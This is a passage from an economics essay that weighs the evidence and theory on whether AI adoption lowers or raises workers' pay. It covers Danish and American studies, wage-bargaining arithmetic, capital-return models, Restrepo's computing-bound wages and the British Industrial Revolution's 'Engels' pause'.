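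*AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's account of a CNBC report, includes further objections. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute considers the sample too small to be convincing. He adds that firms that save money on software may spend it elsewhere and raise other workers' pay, so exposed occupations would fall behind partly because others gained. Technology companies also hired too many people during the pandemic, and the effects of the correction are hard to separate from those of AI. Daron Acemoglu sees no convincing evidence so far of a significant wage effect on any industry or group, though he thinks the evidence on entry-level jobs is growing. He expects that AI may eventually reduce pay more than employment in the United States, where people change jobs easily and the safety net is weak.

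Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* that Slok's theory may explain why some staff resist AI. Such resistance would give firms a reason to share more of the gains, but it is not evidence that pay has fallen.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What it compares | Employment | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers with and without chatbots | No change | No change, with effects above 2% ruled out |
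| Bonin and colleagues | Danish firms that adopted AI in 2023 and firms that did not | 11% behind by late 2025 | No change |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | European firms with more and less AI | No change | Higher at adopters |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | American occupations, young workers | 16% lower | Little change |
| Edlich and Slok | American occupations | No change | 6.7% lower growth |
| *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* | American occupations | Little change in unemployment | Higher |

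The wage results vary most among studies that compare occupations, partly because these comparisons pick up everything that affected pay in each occupation. Comparing accountants who use a chatbot with accountants who don't removes whatever affected all accountants, including any effect of AI on what every accountant can earn. Comparing accountants with nurses captures this occupation-wide effect, which is the one that competitive labour market theory predicts, but it also captures the effects of changes in interest rates, public spending and the demand for software developers after the pandemic. Comparisons between occupations are therefore the most likely to detect a market-wide change in pay but the least able to identify its cause.

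Results also depend on whose pay a study follows. Payroll data cover only people with jobs, so a graduate whom an AI-adopting firm would have hired in 2022 but did not hire in 2025 is missing from that firm's pay records and appears, if at all, in another employer's. Humlum and Vestergaard tracked workers who had been at their workplace before ChatGPT, including those who later changed employers, but this still leaves out people who had not yet started work.

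The period a study covers also matters. Pay records that end in December 2024 cover a time when chatbots could do far less than the AI agents of 2026, which often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The firms in the Danish central bank's study were still falling further behind in late 2025, nearly three years after they began adopting AI.

### Computers, robots and earlier automation

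Economists have mistaken a gap in pay for the effect of a technology before. In 1993 Alan Krueger found that American workers who used computers in the 1980s earned considerably more than others. Four years later John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke replied that people who use pencils at work also earn more, mainly because of the jobs they do. Humlum and Vestergaard note that the higher pay of chatbot users also disappears once they account for who the users are.

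Automation can reduce workers' income without lowering their wage rates. Bessen, Goos, Salomons and van den Berge (2025) followed Dutch workers whose employers made unusually large investments in automation between 2000 and 2016. These workers became more likely to leave their firms and spent more days without work. Over five years they lost wage income equal to about a tenth of one year's earnings, but the daily wages of those in work hardly changed, so a study of the wages of people who stayed would have missed almost all of the loss.

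The same could happen with AI, though the losses would fall on different people. The Dutch losses were greatest for older and long-serving staff. The Danish AI adopters avoided layoffs but recruited less, so any loss falls on people looking for their first or next job. The Dutch firms also made large one-off investments, whereas an AI subscription costs little and a firm can cancel it.

Robots did reduce wages in studies that covered whole local labour markets. Before their study of lost rents, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American areas with more and fewer industrial robots between 1990 and 2007. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.42 percent and reduced employment as a share of the population by 0.2 percentage points. Pay also fell at firms without robots, because their workers had to compete with people the robots had replaced, and this effect had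 17 years to build up.

That result applies only partly to AI. A welding robot takes over a whole task, while the average Danish chatbot user saved 3 percent of working time, and most spent the saved time on other work. Robots were also concentrated in car-making areas, so economists could compare those areas with others. AI reaches offices across a country at about the same time, so any similar effect may be harder to measure.

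### Productivity and pay in whole economies

In the United States, output per hour was growing about twice as fast as real hourly compensation in the third quarter of 2026, and the labour share was at a record low of 53.0 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. By another of the Bureau's measures, the Employment Cost Index, real wages and salaries fell 0.4 percent in the year to June, according to 凤凰网. The two pay measures cover different quarters. Hourly compensation also includes benefits and is affected by changes in the mix of jobs, while the index figure excludes benefits and holds the mix fixed.

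AI cannot yet explain much of this. Executives in the four-country survey estimated that it had raised productivity by only about 0.1 percent a year, a twentieth of the latest American increase in productivity. The labour share was also falling long before chatbots. If later revisions have left the figures comparable, it has fallen since 2018 at about the same pace as in the previous two decades, roughly 0.4 percentage points a year.

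Wage growth was unusually fast during the labour shortages after the pandemic and has since slowed towards its earlier rate. Technology and professional firms have been cutting well-paid jobs while restaurants, hotels and health care have added lower-paid ones, which lowers average pay even if nobody's wage falls. The Employment Cost Index holds the mix of jobs fixed, so this shift cannot explain its decline, but consumer prices rising faster than wages can explain it.

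Denmark is a likely place to see any effect of AI on pay across a whole economy, because 41 percent of its firms use AI, the highest share in the European Union. In the central bank's records for the full population, neither the employment rate nor the hourly pay of young workers has clearly diverged from that of other age groups since 2023. Some industries with many AI-exposed jobs have lost staff, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that pattern to firms that adopted AI. Most of it arises because those industries have more firms that were shrinking anyway. In Germany, agreed pay has yet to catch up with inflation, which has had a much larger effect than anything measured for AI.

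Ordinary revisions to the data could easily hide an effect of AI on national pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated the American labour share for the second quarter of 2026 at 52.8 percent. If the third quarter's 53.0 percent is now the lowest on record, the Bureau must have since raised the second-quarter figure by at least 0.2 points. That revision equals about 0.4 percent of all pay, or four times what workers would gain in a year if employers passed on the full 0.1 percent gain that executives credit to AI.

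## How the gain may reach workers in the long run

Pay has hardly moved so far at firms that use AI, but no study has followed these firms for much more than three years. Over a longer period, competitors can buy the same software, growing firms can bid for each other's staff, investors can invest more capital per worker, and new kinds of work can appear. Any of these could raise real wages, though none is certain to.

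### Lower prices

If the firm with ten workers leaves pay at 50,000 euros after a 2 percent productivity gain, profit per worker rises from 20,000 to 22,000. A competitor with the same software could charge slightly less, still earn more than 20,000 per worker, and take some of the firm's clients. If firms keep undercutting each other until profit is back at 20,000, each worker's output again sells for 100,000 euros, about 2 percent less than it would have at the old prices. If this happened in every industry, the same 50,000 euros in pay would buy what 51,000 bought before. If only the price of tax advice fell by 2 percent, a clerk who spends 1 percent of a 50,000 euro salary on it would save 10 euros a year.

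In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) argue that customers who pay less spend the money they save on other goods and services, which creates jobs for the people who supply them. They concede that this reasoning might not be watertight.

Prices may not fall. German law sets tax advisers' fees, which rose in 2025. Licences and other barriers to entry keep out new firms that would undercut existing ones. Even without such barriers, few rivals may be able to match early adopters for several years, and heavy AI users in the euro area expect to raise their prices faster than other firms. Caselli and Manning show that when firms have market power, technology still raises the pay of at least some workers if mark-ups over cost stay constant, but wages can fall if the technology causes mark-ups to rise.

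The companies that sell AI could also keep the gain. The 2 percent in the example is what remains after the firm has paid for its software. If a few suppliers raised the price by 1,500 euros per worker, the firm would have only 500 euros left to divide between its owner, staff and customers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* models a single supplier, which charges more than competing suppliers would. In the model, firms adopt AI more slowly and the economy produces less. Workers whom AI can replace lose less pay because replacing them costs more, while the people who build AI gain less. The supplier's profit is at first too small to compensate the replaced workers, but as AI improves, the profit grows until a tax on it could compensate them.

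### Better offers elsewhere

If firms respond to the productivity gain by trying to hire more staff instead of cutting prices, it reaches workers as higher money wages. Under the bargaining formula, if the firm with ten workers is the only one to gain 2 percent, its pay rises by just 182 euros, or 0.36 percent, because its workers could still earn no more than 48,000 euros elsewhere.

If every firm gains 2 percent and other employers pay 2 percent more, the outside option rises to 48,960 euros. The rent is then 102,000 − 30,000 − 48,960 = 23,040 euros, and workers get an eleventh of it, or 2,095 euros. The wage rises about 2 percent, to about 51,050 euros. Of the extra 1,055 euros, 873 come from better offers elsewhere and 182 from the firm's own gain. If every owner assumes that other employers will not change what they pay, each will forecast a rise of 182 euros, which is 873 euros too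 low.

| Per worker, in euros | Value added | Capital costs | Outside option | Wage | Change in wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100,000 | 30,000 | 48,000 | 50,000 | |
| One firm gains | 102,000 | 30,000 | 48,000 | 50,182 | +0.4% |
| Every firm gains | 102,000 | 30,000 | 48,960 | 51,055 | +2.1% |
| Every firm gains, and capital costs also rise 2 percent | 102,000 | 30,600 | 48,960 | 51,000 | +2.0% |
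| Every firm gains but wants fewer staff | 102,000 | 30,000 | 47,040 | 49,309 | −1.4% |

In the last row, firms use the software to manage with fewer people. Anyone who leaves a job takes longer to find another, so workers' outside option falls 2 percent. Pay then falls at every firm, including those that have dismissed nobody, even though each worker produces more. This is the task model's displacement effect, operating through wage bargaining. Denmark's steady total employment suggests that this has not happened there yet.

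### More capital behind each worker

Caselli and Manning also make the strongest theoretical case that workers will gain in the end. For an economy with one good and one kind of labour, the argument needs only one line of accounting:

wages = output − materials − (interest rate + depreciation rate) × capital

Suppose new software lets the same people and machines produce 2,000 euros more per worker. If materials, machines and borrowing cost the same as before, the 2,000 euros must all go into wages. Firms will also buy more machines, but under competition the last machine they buy brings in just enough to cover its cost, so buying it doesn't reduce what workers get. At the firm with ten workers, if competition also held profit at 20,000 euros, pay would rise 4 percent, to 52,000 euros.

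The argument assumes that doubling all inputs doubles output, that markets are competitive and that the interest rate stays the same. To show that the average real wage rises when there are many goods and many kinds of workers, Caselli and Manning also assume that investment goods, such as machines, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. If machines get cheaper, the owners of existing machines cannot take the gain. Caselli and Manning note in the published version (2019) that the data support this condition. AI seems to meet it easily. Yango cites an estimate that American spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000 percent. These figures imply that the cost of a given amount of AI output fell by nearly nine-tenths a year.

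The average wage can rise even if most workers lose. Caselli and Manning prove only that at least one group must gain. They also show that everybody gains if people can move freely between occupations, because pay differences then reflect only training and working conditions, and all wages move together. They consider free movement a reasonable approximation, since occupations have grown and shrunk enormously while relative wages have changed modestly. The American clerks Autor and Thompson studied don't fit this pattern, since bookkeeping clerks went from earning 9 percent less than inventory clerks to earning 46 percent more.

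The proof compares an economy before and after it has fully adjusted, so it doesn't show how long workers would wait. Its conclusion also depends heavily on the interest rate. Suppose the 30,000 euros of capital costs per worker are a 10 percent charge on 300,000 euros of capital. If owners demanded a return 0.67 percentage points higher, they would receive another 2,000 euros per worker, the entire gain. Caselli and Manning mention this possibility but see no clear reason why technology would raise the interest rate in the long run.

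In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) supply a reason. Textbook models assume that savers will eventually provide any amount of capital at a fixed return. Moll and colleagues instead assume that families sometimes lose their fortunes, for example because someone dies without leaving anything to the next generation, and have to start saving again from nothing. People will then hold more capital only if it pays more. When automation makes firms want more capital, the return rises and stays higher:

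return on wealth = discount rate + p × σ × capital's share of income

Here the discount rate measures how impatient people are, p is the yearly chance that a family loses its fortune, and σ measures how strongly people prefer to keep their spending steady. Capital's share is net of depreciation. With p at 5 percent and σ at 2, automation that raised capital's share by 2 percentage points would raise the return by 0.2 points. On 300,000 euros of capital, that is 600 euros a year, which would leave 1,400 of the 2,000 euros for pay.

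Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on investors' wealth in the United States has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, even though interest on government bonds has fallen. In their simulation, automating routine jobs lowered the real wages of low and middle earners and produced about 75 percent of the estimated increase in income concentration at the top. The simulation probably overstates the role of automation, because they set the amount of automation to account for the fall in the labour share, which economists also attribute to trade, weaker unions and dominant firms.

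Ageing may help workers. In Yango's model, AI raises the return on capital because firms want more of it, while longer lives lower the return because people save more for retirement. In a country where both happen, owners of capital may capture less of the gain than in the model of Moll and colleagues.

Autor and Kausik are even more optimistic. They argue that in a competitive economy with a lot of capital per worker, a lower labour share can raise wages, because more automated production makes better use of the capital. They estimate that this holds in all twelve industrial countries they studied. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the labour share, for example from 58.4 to 57.8 percent of output, would raise the average wage by 2.4 percent. They add that a fall caused by market power would lower wages instead.

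The size of their effect also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. In the simplest version of their formula, a 1 percent fall in the labour share raises the wage by

labour share × ln(capital per hour worked) − 1 percent

With a labour share of 0.6 and 200 dollars of capital per hour, this gives 0.6 × 5.3 − 1, or a wage gain of about 2.2 percent. If the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, the logarithm of 0.2 is −1.6, and the wage falls by about 2 percent. The choice of unit should not matter, but it does here because the calculation holds technology constant while the labour share changes, and what counts as constant technology depends on the unit. The estimate that a falling labour share produced 16 percent of American real wage growth comes from the same approach, so it deserves the same doubt.

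### New work and the price of computing

New tasks help workers only as long as people do them more cheaply than machines. Caselli and Manning point out that their comparison may fail if firms can build robots identical to people, because labour is then no longer scarce. Several recent papers make roughly that assumption.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of useful work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work. Energy and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while live performance and hospitality probably are not. AI ends up doing all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people. From then on, the price of computing limits every wage. If the computing needed for a clerk's yearly work costs 60,000 euros,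 no employer will pay the clerk more than 60,000, however much the economy grows. Supplementary work pays less than the computing needed to do it would cost, because otherwise firms would automate it. As the economy grows, the labour share therefore falls towards zero.

Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group end up earning at least as much as before AI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced as people had done before, they would earn the old wage. In a competitive economy, nobody can raise total output by moving workers around, so those workers must already be adding at least that much to output where they are. The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on a forecast of which jobs survive.

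Restrepo notes that this guarantee fails if production also needs something scarce, such as land or energy, because the zone would have to compete for it with the AI economy. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, consider the benefit to workers much less certain. They name rare earth minerals as one scarce input, and observe that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, although today's economy is already partly automated. A clerk who earns 50,000 euros may owe part of that to software that makes the work more productive, and Restrepo's argument covers only what the clerk would have earned without the software.

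In his account of the transition, if computing power is scarce, automation spreads gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and each advance in software takes effect at once, wages move in jumps. Workers whose skills remain scarce earn a large premium, which they lose suddenly once AI can do all of their tasks.

Restrepo's figures allow a rough guess at how far away the limit is. All the world's computers together perform about as many operations a second as 1,000 to 100,000 human brains. To match 8 billion people, computing power would have to grow between 80,000 and 8 million times. It grew a thousandfold from 1980 to 2007, and at that pace the growth still needed would take about 45 to 60 years. But AI may need far less computing than a brain to do bookkeeping. Thompson and colleagues report that better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 improved language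 models as much as 22,000 times more computing would have. They also warn that computing may grow more slowly, since the price of a given amount of chip performance fell 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004 but only 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013.

Two other papers describe how people might keep a larger role. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds on the old observation that robots need far more computing for tasks such as walking and handling objects than for logic. If essential physical tasks need enough computing, people keep doing them for a long time and the labour share stays above zero. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers may do most steps of a job almost for free, but output cannot accelerate until they can do nearly all of them. Until then, firms still need people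 for the remaining steps.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives a reason why new tasks may not help workers for long. When an economy needs many different tasks together, it does more of those for which AI has little data, and people do them. That can support wages at first, but the work produces data that trains AI to do it, so in this model wages stagnate in the long run. If a tax practice starts to sell monthly cash-flow advice, for example, every report its clerks write can become training data. How closely the model fits real work depends on who may use such data, since a client's accounts are confidential.

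### The British Industrial Revolution

Economists who doubt that workers will gain quickly often point to Britain between about 1780 and 1840. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose 46 percent over the period, while real wages rose only 12 percent. The worst stretch was from 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew 0.63 percent a year and the real wage did not grow. Over the sixty years after 1840, output per worker rose 90 percent and real wages 123 percent.

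Allen explains both halves of this history through capital. The new techniques needed machines, factories, and houses for the people who moved to the towns, and firms could not easily replace this capital with labour. Capital was therefore scarce, and its return rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent in the middle of the nineteenth. Capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, landowners about a seventh of their rents, and workers on average nothing. These savings financed investment, which by mid-century had caught up with what the new techniques required, and wages then rose with output. The high profits that held pay down therefore also financed its later rise. A model built on these assumptions reproduces the timing of the change.

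Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the size of the pause. He uses newer estimates of British output and distinguishes two measures of real wages. The first divides money wages by the cost of living and shows what workers could buy. The second divides them by the price of everything the economy produced and shows what workers cost their employers relative to the value of their output. Only the second determines the labour share.

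| Growth from 1780 to 1840 | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| Allen | +46% | +12% |
| Crafts, by the cost of living | +38% | +21% |
| Crafts, by the price of output | +38% | +44% |

Wages kept up with output by the second measure but not by the first. Crafts explains the difference by the falling price of manufactured goods such as cotton cloth, much of which Britain exported. The price of British exports relative to imports fell by more than 40 percent between 1801 and 1840. Competition cut prices, but many of the customers were abroad, and British workers spent their money on other things.

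On these figures the labour share hardly changed, at 61 percent in 1770 and 60 percent in 1860. Profits grew from 17 to 31 percent of national income, mostly at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22 to 8.5 percent. Allen had set the labour share in his model to 68 percent in 1770 and 58 percent in 1860, so if Crafts is right, most of the fall that the model explains did not happen. Other historians are more optimistic about living standards. Crafts reports that Humphries and Weisdorf estimate real wage growth of 35 percent from 1780 to 1840, and that Clark estimates 46.5 percent. Neither Crafts nor Allen finds Clark's wage figures more convincing than the older ones.

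The disputed pause is smaller in Crafts's figures but does not disappear. In those figures, output per worker rose 11 percent between 1790 and 1820, while what workers could buy rose 2 percent. Someone who started work in 1790 could have spent thirty years in a growing economy with almost no rise in living standards. A survey that asks employers about the next three years would not detect a recovery that far off.

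The length of the British delay is a poor guide to AI, though. Crafts calculates that steam power added 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, and 0.41 points at its peak between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after James Watt's patent. American executives expect AI to add 0.75 points a year within three years. Britain's population was also growing about three times as fast as before. Crafts estimates from earlier experience that, without the new industries, the extra people would have cut real wages by about 25 percent by 1820. Most rich countries now have ageing populations, which makes workers scarcer. Companies can also now raise money around the world, so a shortage of savings should hold back investment less than it did in Allen's account of Britain.

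The history of the handloom weavers may be more relevant, because machines first raised their pay and then lowered it. Cheap machine-spun yarn increased the demand for weaving, and weekly earnings rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Power looms then began to do the weaving too. By 1830 earnings were back at 75 pence, and the number of weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. The share of families in lower-middle-class occupations grew from 8.6 percent in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846.
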